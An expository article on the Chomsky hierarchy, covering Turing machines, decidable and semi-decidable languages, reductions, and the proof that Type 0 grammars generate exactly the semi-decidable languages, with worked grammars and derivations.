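# The Chomsky Hierarchy and the Undecidability of Program Properties

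## What does it mean to decide a question about programs?

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies formal languages, which are sets of strings of symbols, into four types according to the grammars that generate them. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1950s, and computer scientists use it to describe programming languages and to compare the power of different kinds of computing machine. Grammars of the most general type can carry out any computation that a computer program can, so theorems from mathematical logic about what programs cannot do apply to these grammars too. The best known of these theorems concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the limit to a very wide class of questions about what programs compute, including whether they are correct.

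These theorems grew out of a problem in logic. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine, in finitely many operations, whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. They called this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, its appeal was certainty in both directions. A mathematician who finds a proof knows that the statement is provable, but one who fails to find a proof cannot be sure that none exists. A decision procedure would give an answer either way. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined what counts as a procedure and independently proved that none solves the problem, Turing in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*.

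### Questions as sets of strings

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1} or the characters on a keyboard. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet. For example, 0110 is a string over {0, 1}, and so is the empty string, which has no symbols. A language is any set of strings over a fixed alphabet, whether or not the strings mean anything. The set of all binary strings that end in 0 is a language.

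Any yes-or-no question about a range of inputs corresponds to a language, the set of strings for which the answer is yes. For example, even numbers written in binary are exactly those that end in 0, so asking whether a number is even is the same as asking whether its binary form belongs to the language of strings ending in 0. Inputs other than numbers can also be written as strings. *Automata, Computability, and Complexity* (Lynch, 2010), a set of MIT lectures, encodes a network as a list of its points followed by a list of its links, so ((1, 2, 3), ((1, 2), (2, 3))) stands for three points in a row. The question of whether a network contains a closed loop then corresponds to the language of all such lists whose networks contain one.

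### Turing machines

Turing modeled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each square holds one symbol or is blank. At each step, the current state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next. These rules make up the machine's program.

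A machine with four rules can determine whether a string of 1s has even length. It starts in the state "even" with its head on the leftmost 1.

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 1 | blank | right | odd |
| odd | 1 | blank | right | even |
| even | blank | blank | right | halt, answer yes |
| odd | blank | blank | right | halt, answer no |

On the input 111, the machine erases the first 1 and enters "odd", erases the second and returns to "even", then erases the third and enters "odd" again. The next square is blank, so the machine halts with the answer no. This task needs no memory beyond the state. For harder tasks, such as multiplication, a machine writes intermediate results on the tape and reads them later.

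Turing's machines had no halting state. He designed them to print the digits of a number, and his first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the logician Emil Post, who wanted to define what it means for a problem to be solvable, introduced the halting state.

A table of rules is a finite piece of text, so a program is itself a string. Turing gave a code for writing it. He numbered the states and the symbols, wrote state *i* as D followed by *i* copies of A, wrote symbol *j* as D followed by *j* copies of C, and used R and L for the moves. The blank is symbol 0 and the digit 0 is symbol 1, so the rule "in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right and enter state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Semicolons separate the rules. Replacing each character with a digit turns the whole program into a whole number, in which this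 rule appears as 313325311. Programmers rely on programs being strings whenever they use a compiler, which takes the text of another program as its input.

Turing used this code to build a universal machine, which can simulate any other machine. Its tape holds the coded rules of some machine M, followed by a record of M's tape contents, head position and current state. The universal machine finds the rule that matches M's state and scanned symbol, writes out an updated record, and repeats. It has a fixed number of states and symbols, but it can simulate machines with any number of either because it works only on their coded forms. Lynch compares the universal machine to an interpreter for a programming language.

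We can now treat questions about programs the same way as questions about numbers. We encode a machine M and an input *w* together as one string, and the question "Does M answer yes on *w*?" becomes the language of all such strings for which M answers yes on *w*.

### The Church–Turing thesis

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. If the thesis is true, a proof that no Turing machine can do something also shows that no effective method can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the usual conditions for a method to be effective. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions and produce the result in finitely many steps if followed without mistakes. A person must also be able, in principle, to follow it with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity.

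This is a thesis and not a theorem, because it equates a mathematical definition with an informal idea. Turing wrote that all arguments for it are bound to be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Later logicians have derived versions of it from axioms about computation, but the claim that these axioms cover every effective method is unproved in the same way.

The evidence for the Church–Turing thesis is strong. Church had defined computation through a calculus of repeated substitution, and other logicians used systems of equations or rules for rewriting strings. All these definitions yield the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the definitions could agree and still share a systematic error. Turing's main argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it does not depend on agreement between definitions. He argued that a person calculating by rote can distinguish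 only finitely many symbols, can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. He then showed that a machine can reproduce every step of such a calculation. To refute this argument, a critic would have to find some part of routine calculation that Turing's analysis omits.

Undecidability results apply to ordinary software without relying on the Church–Turing thesis. Turing machines and programming languages such as Python can provably simulate each other, assuming Python has unlimited memory, so if no Turing machine solves a problem, no Python program solves it either. The thesis is needed only for the wider conclusion that no mechanical method of any kind solves the problem.

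### Decidable and semi-decidable languages

A language is decidable if one procedure halts on every string and correctly answers whether the string belongs to the language. The four-rule machine above shows that the set of even-length strings of 1s is decidable. A language is semi-decidable if one procedure halts on every string in the language and runs forever on every other string.

Suppose that when the four-rule machine reads a blank in the state "odd", it instead moves right and stays in "odd". On an odd-length input, it now keeps moving right along the blank tape forever, so it only semi-decides the language. The language is still decidable, because a language is decidable if at least one machine decides it, and the original machine does.

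For some questions, no procedure can always give an answer. One is whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. A program can try every combination of integers and halt when it finds a solution. It will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever, and someone who has watched it run for a year cannot tell from that whether a solution exists. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method that would decide every such equation. Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, wrote that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and Yuri Matiyasevich completed one in 1970. The language of solvable equations is therefore semi-decidable but not decidable.

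Logicians also call semi-decidable languages recursively enumerable, because a program can list their members. The program runs one step of the test on the first string, then two steps on each of the first two strings, and so on, printing a string whenever its test halts. It moves between strings this way because the test on any one string may never finish, which would keep the program from reaching the rest. Every member eventually appears on the list. Conversely, anyone who has a program that lists the members can semi-decide the language by waiting for a given string to appear.

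Post proved how the two notions fit together. The complement of a language is the set of strings that are not in it. *A language is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are semi-decidable.*

Suppose first that some procedure decides a language L. A version that loops forever instead of answering no semi-decides L, and a version that loops forever instead of answering yes semi-decides the complement of L.

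Suppose that a procedure Y halts exactly on the strings in L, and a procedure N halts exactly on the strings outside L. To decide whether a string *w* is in L, we can run Y and N on *w*, alternating one step of each until one of them halts. Exactly one will halt after finitely many steps, and the answer is yes if it is Y and no if it is N. This combined procedure always halts with the right answer, so L is decidable. We have to alternate because Y never halts on a string outside L, so if we waited for Y to finish before starting N, we would never start N.

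It follows that if a language is semi-decidable but not decidable, its complement is not semi-decidable. For the polynomial equations, no procedure halts on every equation without an integer solution and on no others. Mathematicians can still prove that particular equations have no integer solution. For example, 2*x* + 4*y* = 1 has none, because the left side is always even for integers *x* and *y*.

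Undecidable languages must exist because there are more languages than programs to decide them. Every program is a finite string, so one can number the programs first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets implies that no such numbering can cover all languages. This counting argument does not identify any particular undecidable language. Logicians mostly find those by reduction.

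### Reduction

A reduction of problem A to problem B is a computable translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Given a decision procedure for B, we can decide A by translating each instance and running the procedure on the result. Therefore, if A is undecidable, so is B.

Let A be the question whether a polynomial equation has a solution in integers, and let B be the question whether it has a solution in non-negative integers (0, 1, 2 and so on). To translate an instance of A into an instance of B, replace each variable *x* by *u* − *v*, using two new variables each time. For example, the only solution of *x* + 3 = 0 is −3, which is negative, but the translated equation *u* − *v* + 3 = 0 has the non-negative solution *u* = 0, *v* = 3. The translation works because every integer is a difference of two non-negative integers, and every such difference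 is an integer. Since A is undecidable, B is too.

To show that a new problem is undecidable, one translates a problem already known to be undecidable into the new one. Translating the new problem into an undecidable one does not prove this, since one can translate even very easy problems into undecidable ones.

### One program and every program

Undecidability concerns infinite collections of questions. A single yes-or-no question is always trivially decidable, because either a program that always prints yes or one that always prints no gives the right answer. Post observed that every finite set of numbers is similarly decidable, because a procedure can compare any number with a list of the set's members. He added in a footnote that whether anyone can discover what is on the list is a matter for the theory of proof.

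An example from Lynch shows the difference between a program deciding a set and somebody being able to prove that it does. A process starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even or replaces it with three times itself plus one if it is odd, stopping when it reaches 1. The set of starting numbers from which this process stops is semi-decidable, because a program can run the process and answer yes if it stops. If the Collatz conjecture is true, the process stops from every starting number, so a program that always answers yes decides the set, whether or not anybody can prove that it does.

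The same distinction applies to checking software. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, for example "given any list of numbers, output the same numbers in increasing order". Whether one particular sorting program meets this specification is a single question, and a programmer may well be able to prove the answer. General verification is the problem of deciding the language of all programs that meet the specification. It requires one procedure that takes the text of any program, always halts, and correctly answers yes or no. A procedure that runs forever on some programs, or returns "unknown" for them, does not solve the problem, no matter how many others it handles correctly.

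## How does the Chomsky hierarchy classify grammars and machines?

Most languages of interest contain infinitely many strings, so nobody can specify one by listing them all. A decision procedure specifies a language by testing whether a string belongs to it, while a grammar does so by building the language's strings one replacement at a time.

A grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules over two kinds of symbol. Terminals are the letters of the language's alphabet. Variables stand for parts of a string that the rules have yet to fill in, and one of them is the start symbol, usually written S. A rule α → β lets us replace α with β wherever α occurs in a string. A derivation is a sequence of such replacements beginning with the start symbol. The grammar generates every string of terminals that some derivation produces.

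Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) gives a small grammar for a fragment of English. The grammar's terminals are English words, and NP and VP are variables for noun phrases and verb phrases.

- Sentence → NP VP
- VP → Verb NP
- NP → the man
- NP → the book
- Verb → took

One derivation is Sentence ⇒ NP VP ⇒ the man VP ⇒ the man Verb NP ⇒ the man took NP ⇒ the man took the book. The rules also generate "the book took the man", which is grammatical but odd. Often several rules apply to the same string, and any of them may be used. In some grammars a derivation can reach a string that still contains variables but to which no rule applies, in which case it generates nothing.

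### The origin of the hierarchy

Emil Post devised rewriting systems around 1920, long before linguists used them. Geoffrey Pullum writes in *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post* that Post wanted to describe logical inference as the manipulation of symbols, without regard to their meaning. Illness and rejections delayed Post's work, and the first full account of these systems appeared only in 1943.

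Post's rules could be more elaborate than a grammar's, because they could move whole substrings around. For example, one system starts from the string AB1 and has two rules, in which X and Y stand for any strings: AXBY → AYBXY and AXBY → X. It generates the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, written as rows of 1s. The derivation of 2 is AB1 ⇒ A1B1 ⇒ A1B11 ⇒ A11B111 ⇒ 11. The symbols A and B appear only during derivations, like the variables of a grammar.

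In 1947 Post studied simpler rules, which replace one fixed substring with another. In 1914 the mathematician Axel Thue had asked for a method to determine whether such replacements, usable in both directions, can turn one given string into another. In a puzzle by Pullum, the interchangeable pairs are *au* and *en*, *fo* and *ga*, *n* and *ni*, *n* and *nu*, and *ol* and *us*. These replacements turn "fool" into "genius" by way of "gaol", "gaus", "gens" and "genus". Post proved that no method answers every question of this kind.

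Chomsky wanted a grammar that would generate all the sentences of English and no others, and that would reveal their structure. In 1956 he argued that a device with a fixed number of states, producing words from left to right, could not do this. English contains pairs of words that depend on each other, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", and one pair can enclose another, as in "If either it rains or it snows, then we stay in". The device must remember each open pair, and English grammar sets no limit on the nesting. Chomsky accepted that a fixed number of states would suffice if sentences had a maximum length, since even a list of all the sentences would then count as a grammar, but he thought such a grammar would be too complex to be useful.

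Chomsky preferred rules that replace one symbol at a time, like those for "the man took the book". We can draw a derivation with such rules as a tree, in which each variable branches into the symbols that replace it. The tree shows how words group into phrases, which can explain ambiguity. "They are flying planes" has one tree in which "flying planes" is a phrase and another in which "are flying" is a phrase, matching its two meanings. Chomsky did not know whether rules of this kind could generate all of English, but he thought they would describe it clumsily. He proposed adding transformations, which rearrange whole sentences, for example from active to passive.

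The four types date from Chomsky (1959), *On certain formal properties of grammars*, published in *Information and Control*. The paper starts with unrestricted rules, imposes increasingly strict restrictions, and proves that each one excludes some languages that the previous one allows. Chomsky considered the unrestricted Type 0 too general to be informative about natural language. Finding that English has a Type 0 grammar would show only that some program could list its sentences.

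### The four rule formats

In the table, A and B are single variables, *a* is a single terminal, and Greek letters stand for strings of terminals and variables. The strings α and ω must each contain at least one symbol, while β, φ and ψ may be empty.

| Type | Usual name | Rules allowed | Matching machine | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Regular | A → *a*B or A → *a* | Finite automaton | Current state only |
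| 2 | Context-free | A → ω | Pushdown automaton | A stack |
| 1 | Context-sensitive | φAψ → φωψ | Linear bounded automaton | Tape in proportion to the input |
| 0 | Unrestricted | α → β | Turing machine | Unlimited tape |

A Type 2 rule replaces a single variable regardless of its neighbors. A Type 1 rule also replaces one variable, but it may require particular strings φ and ψ on either side, which it leaves unchanged. Every Type 3 rule fits the Type 2 format, every Type 2 rule fits the Type 1 format (with φ and ψ empty), and every Type 1 rule fits the Type 0 format. A language can have grammars of several types, and we classify it by the most restricted of them.

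Under Chomsky's definitions, rules of Types 1, 2 and 3 never shorten a string, so these grammars cannot generate the empty string. Modern definitions allow the rule S → ε, where ε is the empty string, as long as S does not appear on the right of any rule. Hopcroft and Ullman (1969), in *Formal Languages and Their Relation to Automata*, prove that adding the empty string to a language of one of these types, or removing it, leaves the language in the same type. They also define Type 1 differently, requiring only that the right side of each rule be at least as long as the left. This permits rules that Chomsky's format excludes, but the two definitions yield the same languages.

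In 1959, only the two ends of the hierarchy corresponded to known machines, Type 0 to Turing machines and Type 3 to finite automata. Chomsky and others matched Type 2 to pushdown automata in the early 1960s. For Type 1, John Myhill defined a deterministic version of the linear bounded automaton in 1960, and Peter Landweber showed in 1963 that every language it accepts is context-sensitive. In 1964, S.-Y. Kuroda showed that the nondeterministic version, which allows a choice of moves, accepts exactly the context-sensitive languages.

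### Type 3 and finite automata

The rules S → *a*S and S → *a* generate the language *a*ⁿ, which consists of all strings of one or more *a*'s. The derivation of *aaa* is S ⇒ *a*S ⇒ *aa*S ⇒ *aaa*. Until the last step, each string in a Type 3 derivation ends in exactly one variable, and this variable alone determines what can follow.

A finite automaton reads its input once, from left to right, and changes state after each symbol. It cannot write anything. It accepts the input if it finishes in an accepting state. For *a*ⁿ, two states are enough. The automaton starts in a non-accepting state, moves to an accepting state on the first *a*, and stays there for every later *a*. If the input can contain other letters, any of them sends the automaton to a third, non-accepting state that it can never leave.

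We can convert any Type 3 grammar into a finite automaton by treating its variables as states. The rule A → *a*B becomes a move from state A to state B on reading *a*, and the rule A → *a* becomes a move from A to an accepting state. The resulting automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that it has several possible moves for the same state and symbol. It accepts an input if at least one sequence of moves reads the whole input and ends in an accepting state. Nondeterministic finite automata recognize no more languages than deterministic ones, because a deterministic automaton can keep track of the set of all states that the nondeterministic one could be in.

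A finite automaton can store any fixed amount of information. The four-rule Turing machine for even-length strings needed only this kind of memory, since its state recorded whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. No finite automaton can record the number itself, because it has no upper limit.

### Type 2 and pushdown automata

The language *a*ⁿ*b*ⁿ consists of the strings *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, with equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s. No finite automaton accepts exactly these strings. To prove this, suppose that one with *k* states does, and that it reads *k* copies of *a* followed by *k* copies of *b*. Counting the moment before the first symbol and the moment after each *a* gives *k* + 1 moments. The automaton has only *k* states, so it must be in the same state at two of these moments, after *i* copies of *a* and after *j* copies, where *i* is less than *j*.

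The *j* − *i* letters between these moments take the automaton around a loop. If we insert another *j* − *i* copies of *a* here, the automaton goes around the loop once more and returns to the same state, then reads the rest of the input as before and accepts. But this input has *k* + (*j* − *i*) *a*'s and only *k* *b*'s, so it is not in the language. The supposed automaton therefore does not exist, however large *k* is. Computer scientists call this a pumping argument because it repeats part of a string to produce longer strings that the machine must also accept.

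The Type 2 rules S → *a*S*b* and S → *ab* do generate the language. For example, S ⇒ *a*S*b* ⇒ *aa*S*bb* ⇒ *aaabbb*. Each step adds one *a* and one *b*, and the only variable stays between them, so the number of *a*s always equals the number of *b*s.

The matching machine is the pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. It can put a symbol on top of the stack or remove the top symbol, but it can reach a lower symbol only by removing everything above it. To recognize *a*ⁿ*b*ⁿ, it puts a marker on the stack for each *a* and removes one for each *b*. It accepts if the markers run out exactly at the end of the input and no *a* comes after a *b*. The stack has no maximum height, so the same machine works for every *n*.

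Nondeterminism adds power to pushdown automata but not to finite automata. For example, no deterministic pushdown automaton recognizes the language of even-length palindromes, such as *abba*. A pushdown automaton can store the first half of the string on its stack and compare it with the second half, but nothing in the input marks the middle. A nondeterministic machine can guess where the middle is, and it accepts if some guess leads to a match.

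Programming languages have the same nested structure, with brackets inside brackets and blocks inside blocks. The designers of ALGOL, an early programming language, defined its syntax with a context-free grammar, and compilers have used such grammars to analyze programs ever since. The grammar determines which texts are well-formed programs, but not what those programs do when they run.

### Type 1 and linear bounded automata

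A pushdown automaton cannot recognize *a*ⁿ*b*ⁿ*c*ⁿ, in which three letters must occur equally often. If it removes its stack markers to check the *b*'s, it has none left to check the *c*'s. A second pumping argument shows that no other way of using the stack works and that no Type 2 grammar generates the language.

Suppose a Type 2 grammar generates *a*ⁿ*b*ⁿ*c*ⁿ. It has finitely many variables, so the derivation tree of a long enough string must contain a path on which some variable A occurs twice. The part of the tree between the two occurrences turns A into *v*A*x*, where the strings *v* and *x* are not both empty. Since a Type 2 rule applies to a variable regardless of the symbols around it, we can repeat this part as often as we like, and each repetition adds another *v* and another *x* to the string. Neither *v* nor *x* can contain two different letters, because repeating it would put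 letters in the wrong order. So the repetitions add at most two of the three letters, and the string no longer has equal numbers of all three.

Hopcroft and Ullman give seven rules that do generate the language:

1. S → *a*SBC
2. S → *a*BC
3. CB → BC
4. *a*B → *ab*
5. *b*B → *bb*
6. *b*C → *bc*
7. *c*C → *cc*

The derivation of *aabbcc* is

S ⇒ *a*SBC ⇒ *aa*BCBC ⇒ *aa*BBCC ⇒ *aab*BCC ⇒ *aabb*CC ⇒ *aabbc*C ⇒ *aabbcc*.

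Rules 1 and 2 create equal numbers of *a*'s, B's and C's, rule 3 sorts the B's before the C's, and the other rules turn the B's and C's into terminals from left to right. A derivation that converts a C too early gets stuck. For example, rules 4 and 6 turn *aa*BCBC into *aabc*BC. The remaining B follows a *c*, where no rule applies to it. The grammar therefore generates only strings in the right order.

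Rule 3 swaps two variables, so it does not fit Chomsky's format, which replaces one variable at a time. Four rules with two extra variables W and Z have the same effect: CB → CZ, CZ → WZ, WZ → WC and WC → BC.

A linear bounded automaton is a nondeterministic Turing machine that can use only an amount of tape proportional to the length of its input. To recognize *a*ⁿ*b*ⁿ*c*ⁿ, it first checks that the letters come in the right order. It then sweeps repeatedly across the input, crossing off one *a*, one *b* and one *c* each time. It accepts if it crosses off the last of each letter on the same sweep. It needs no extra tape because it writes over the input.

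The same limit on tape is enough to recognize the language of any Type 1 grammar. The automaton keeps its input on one track of the tape and carries out a derivation on a second track of equal length, guessing which rule to apply at each step. It accepts if the derivation produces the input. Type 1 rules never shorten a string, so every string in a derivation of the input fits on the second track, and the automaton can abandon any attempt that runs out of room.

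### Decidable languages beyond Type 1

This bound on length also makes every Type 1 language decidable. Only finitely many strings are no longer than a given string *w*, so a procedure can list the ones the grammar can derive and check whether *w* is among them. Some decidable languages, however, have no Type 1 grammar. Chomsky showed this in a footnote to his 1959 paper, using an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

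The argument begins with two lists, one of all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, ...) and one of all Type 1 grammars whose terminals are 0 and 1 (G₁, G₂, G₃, ...). Grammars, like Turing machines, can be coded as strings, so a program can produce the second list by going through all binary strings in order and keeping those that encode Type 1 grammars.

Let P be the language that contains *x*ᵢ exactly when Gᵢ does not generate *x*ᵢ. The table illustrates this with made-up entries. Each row shows which strings belong to a language, and we get the last row by reversing the diagonal entries.

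| Language | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by G₁ | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Generated by G₂ | no | **no** | yes | no |
| Generated by G₃ | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Generated by G₄ | no | yes | no | **no** |
| P | no | yes | no | yes |

P is decidable because a procedure can find a given string's position *i* in the list of strings, find Gᵢ in the list of grammars, determine whether Gᵢ generates the string, and give the opposite answer. But no Type 1 grammar generates P. If some Gⱼ did, then xⱼ would belong to P exactly when Gⱼ generates it, whereas by definition xⱼ belongs to P exactly when Gⱼ does not generate it.

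This argument depends very little on grammars, and Hopcroft and Ullman set the general version as an exercise. Suppose a program lists machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each of which halts on every input and answers yes or no. We can define a new language by running Mᵢ on *x*ᵢ and reversing its answer. The new language is decidable because every Mᵢ halts, but it differs from the language of each Mᵢ on the string *x*ᵢ. So *no computable list of deciders covers every decidable language.* Adding a decider for the missing language does not help, because the extended list misses another language.

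The result applies to any programming language whose programs all halt, provided that a computer can list and run them. Some decidable language will have no decider written in that programming language. A list of all Turing machines includes a decider for every decidable language, but it also includes machines that run forever on some inputs. No program can list exactly the machines that always halt, because that list would include a decider for every decidable language, which the result rules out.

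### Type 0 and Turing machines

Type 0 grammars generate every decidable language, and also languages that are only semi-decidable. Unlike the rules of the other types, their rules can erase symbols. In the following grammar, L and R mark the ends of a string, and the variable D doubles each *a* it passes.

- S → L*a*R
- L → LD
- D*a* → *aa*D
- DR → R
- L → ε
- R → ε

To derive *aa*, we write S ⇒ L*a*R ⇒ LD*a*R ⇒ L*aa*DR ⇒ L*aa*R ⇒ *aa*R ⇒ *aa*. Each additional D that moves across the string doubles the number of *a*'s, giving 4, 8, 16 and so on. The last three rules shorten the string, so this is a Type 0 grammar. A Type 1 grammar can also generate this language, which consists of the strings of *a*'s whose length is a power of two.

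One language that requires Type 0 is the set of coded descriptions of Turing machines that halt when started on a blank tape. A universal machine can semi-decide this language by simulating the described machine and halting if it halts. The simulation may need far more tape than the description occupies, and no algorithm can compute a limit in advance for every machine that halts. The language is undecidable, so it cannot be Type 1.

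A grammar for it has too many rules to write out here, but its derivations have a simple form. Some rules write the code of an arbitrary machine M, followed by a record of M's tape and state at the start. Others update the record one step at a time. If the record reaches a halting state, a final group of rules erases it:

S ⇒ … ⇒ (code of M)(record at the start) ⇒ … ⇒ (code of M)(record after halting) ⇒ … ⇒ code of M.

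If M never halts, the record never disappears, and the derivation never produces a string of terminals. The erased record may have been far longer than the code that remains, so we cannot tell from the length of the final string how long the strings in its derivation had to be.

A construction by Hopcroft and Ullman shows that erasing accounts for the entire difference between Types 0 and 1. It starts with any Type 0 grammar and adds copies of a new terminal *c* to the right side of each shortening rule until both sides have equal length. It then adds rules that let *c* move right past variables, so that it doesn't block other rules. No rule of the new grammar shortens a string, so its language is Type 1 and therefore decidable. Deleting every *c* from the strings of this language gives back the original language, which may be undecidable.

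## Why are Type-0 grammars as powerful as computer programs?

The grammar for halting machines in the last section imitates a Turing machine step by step. The same method turns any Turing machine into a Type 0 grammar. Conversely, a program can search through the derivations of any Type 0 grammar. Together, these constructions prove that *Type 0 grammars generate exactly the semi-decidable languages*. Since Turing machines and ordinary programming languages can simulate each other, these are also the languages that programs with unlimited memory can semi-decide.

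### Writing a machine's run as strings

A configuration of a Turing machine consists of its tape contents, its head position and its current state. We can write it as a single string by listing the tape symbols and inserting a symbol for the state just to the left of the scanned symbol. Turing used this notation in 1936. He found it harder to read than writing the state underneath the scanned symbol, but more useful for proofs.

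Take the four-rule machine from the first section, which determines whether a row of 1s has even length. Let E and O stand for the states "even" and "odd", Y and N for halting with the answer yes or no, and □ for a blank square. On the input 11, the machine passes through four configurations:

E11□ ⇒ □O1□ ⇒ □□E□ ⇒ □□□Y

Each step changes only the state symbol and the symbol to its right, so we can express the machine's four rules as rewriting rules:

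- E1 → □O
- O1 → □E
- E□ → □Y
- O□ → □N

Suppose a machine in state *q* scanning *a* writes *b*, moves right and enters state *p*. The matching rewriting rule is *qa* → *bp*. If the machine moves left instead, the state symbol has to swap places with the symbol before it, so we need a rule *cqa* → *pcb* for every symbol *c* that could be there. A machine has finitely many states and symbols, so the list of rules is finite.

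A configuration contains only one state symbol, and the state and the scanned symbol determine the machine's next step. At most one rewriting rule therefore applies to any configuration, and a derivation from a configuration has to follow the machine's run.

Post (1947) used this translation in *Recursive Unsolvability of a Problem of Thue* to settle Thue's question about replacing substrings. Because a tape is unlimited but a string is finite, he put a marker *h* at each end of the string and included a rule that inserts another blank square when the head is about to move past a marker.

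Thue's replacements work in both directions, like the ones that turn "fool" into "genius", and running a machine's rules backward can lead to configurations that the machine would never have reached from its input. Post proved that backward replacements still can't connect a starting configuration to a successful end unless the machine itself gets there. He added rules that erase the tape after a positive answer, so that every successful run ends in the same final string. Suppose that a chain of forward and backward replacements leads from this final string to a starting configuration. The chain must begin with a backward replacement, because no forward rule applies to the final string. At most one forward rule applies to any configuration, so a forward replacement that comes straight after a backward one undoes it. We can delete such pairs until only backward replacements remain. The reversed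 chain is then an ordinary run of the machine. We could therefore use a method for answering Thue's question to determine which runs succeed, but Post chose a machine for which no method can do that.

### From a run to a derivation

These rules do not yet make a grammar for the machine's language. A derivation must start with S and end with the input, but with these rules we start with the input and end with whatever the machine leaves on its tape. Our machine leaves nothing, because it erases every 1 it reads.

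The grammar can generate an arbitrary input, keep a copy of it while simulating the machine, and output the copy only if the machine accepts. NPTEL's *Chomsky Hierarchy*, a set of Indian university course notes, does this by giving every square a symbol with two parts, one for its original content and one for its current content. Our machine needs only three of these symbols: I for a square that held a 1 and still does, X for a square that held a 1 and is now blank, and □ for a square that was blank from the start. The complete grammar has ten rules.

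| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Generate an input | (1) S → ET, (2) T → IT, (3) T → □ |
| Run the machine | (4) EI → XO, (5) OI → XE, (6) E□ → □Y, (7) O□ → □N |
| Release the input | (8) □Y → Y, (9) XY → Y1, (10) Y → ε |

The derivation of 11 goes through all three stages:

S ⇒ ET ⇒ EIT ⇒ EIIT ⇒ EII□
⇒ XOI□ ⇒ XXE□ ⇒ XX□Y
⇒ XXY ⇒ XY1 ⇒ Y11 ⇒ 11

The first line sets up the machine with two 1s on its tape. The second line is the run shown earlier, except that each erased square is now marked X to record that it held a 1. On the third line, Y moves left and turns every X back into a 1.

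For the input 1, the run is EI□ ⇒ XO□ ⇒ X□N. No rule applies to this last string, which still contains variables, so the derivation produces nothing. Using rule 10 too early also produces nothing. For example, XXY ⇒ XX leaves two X's that no rule can change. The grammar therefore generates exactly the even-length rows of 1s, including the empty string.

A Type 3 grammar could generate this language with far fewer rules, but our construction works for every Turing machine. If a machine needs more blank squares, extra rules let T produce any number of them. A derivation that produces too few gets stuck, but a halting run uses finitely many squares, so another derivation produces enough. If a machine runs forever on an input, no derivation for that input reaches the third stage.

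University of Texas at Austin's *Grammars and Turing Machines* gives another construction, which needs no copy because it runs the machine backward. It requires a machine that erases its tape before halting, as ours does. The grammar first produces a final configuration and then applies the machine's rules in reverse:

□□□Y ⇒ □□E□ ⇒ □O1□ ⇒ E11□

A few more rules remove the E and the blank, leaving 11. Markers at both ends of the string ensure that these rules apply only to a starting configuration.

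Programs do more than answer yes or no, and so can rewriting rules. The Texas notes include a two-rule system that doubles a number written as a row of 1s. The input stands between two copies of a marker S, and the rules are S1 → 11S and SS → ε. For the number three, the derivation is

S111S ⇒ 11S11S ⇒ 1111S1S ⇒ 111111SS ⇒ 111111.

The notes also state the general result that rewriting rules can compute a function in this way exactly when a Turing machine can.

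### Searching through derivations

For any Type 0 grammar, we can write a program that halts exactly on the strings the grammar generates. Several rules may apply to a string, and one rule may apply in several places, so the program uses a breadth-first search. It finds every string that one replacement can produce from S, then every string that two replacements can produce, and so on. It halts if and only if it finds the input string.

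The doubling grammar from the last section has the rules S → L*a*R, L → LD, D*a* → *aa*D, DR → R, L → ε and R → ε. The search begins as follows.

| Replacements | Strings |
|---|---|
| 0 | S |
| 1 | L*a*R |
| 2 | LD*a*R, *a*R, L*a* |
| 3 | LDD*a*R, L*aa*DR, D*a*R, LD*a*, *a* |

The string *a* appears after three replacements, and *aa* appears after six. Every row is finite because a finite string has finitely many places to apply finitely many rules. The program therefore finishes each row and moves on to the next. If a string has a derivation with *k* replacements, the program finds that string by row *k*.

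The order of the search matters because a program that followed one derivation as far as possible before trying another might apply L → LD forever, producing LD*a*R, LDD*a*R, LDDD*a*R and so on, and never find even the string *a*. University of Chicago's *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 25* first uses a nondeterministic Turing machine that guesses which rule to apply and where, then replaces it with a deterministic machine that searches all the possible guesses breadth-first.

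Both constructions are much easier to describe than to work out in full detail. Dvorak and Blanchette (2023) built a library of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They based it on grammars instead of Turing machines because grammars are easier to define and reason about. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) still described proving the two equivalent as an ambitious future goal, and noted that Lean's users had not agreed on how to define the language a Turing machine recognizes. Langlib, another Lean library, now contains a complete proof. According to its page on Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, Langlib's developers created a large part of the library with the help of Aristotle, an AI system that writes formal proofs.

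Langlib's version of the search, outlined in *Turing machines recognize exactly the recursively enumerable languages (TM = RE)*, goes through finite sequences of strings and tests whether each one is a derivation of the input. Each test finishes, because it only compares each string with the next, but the search may go on forever if there is no derivation.

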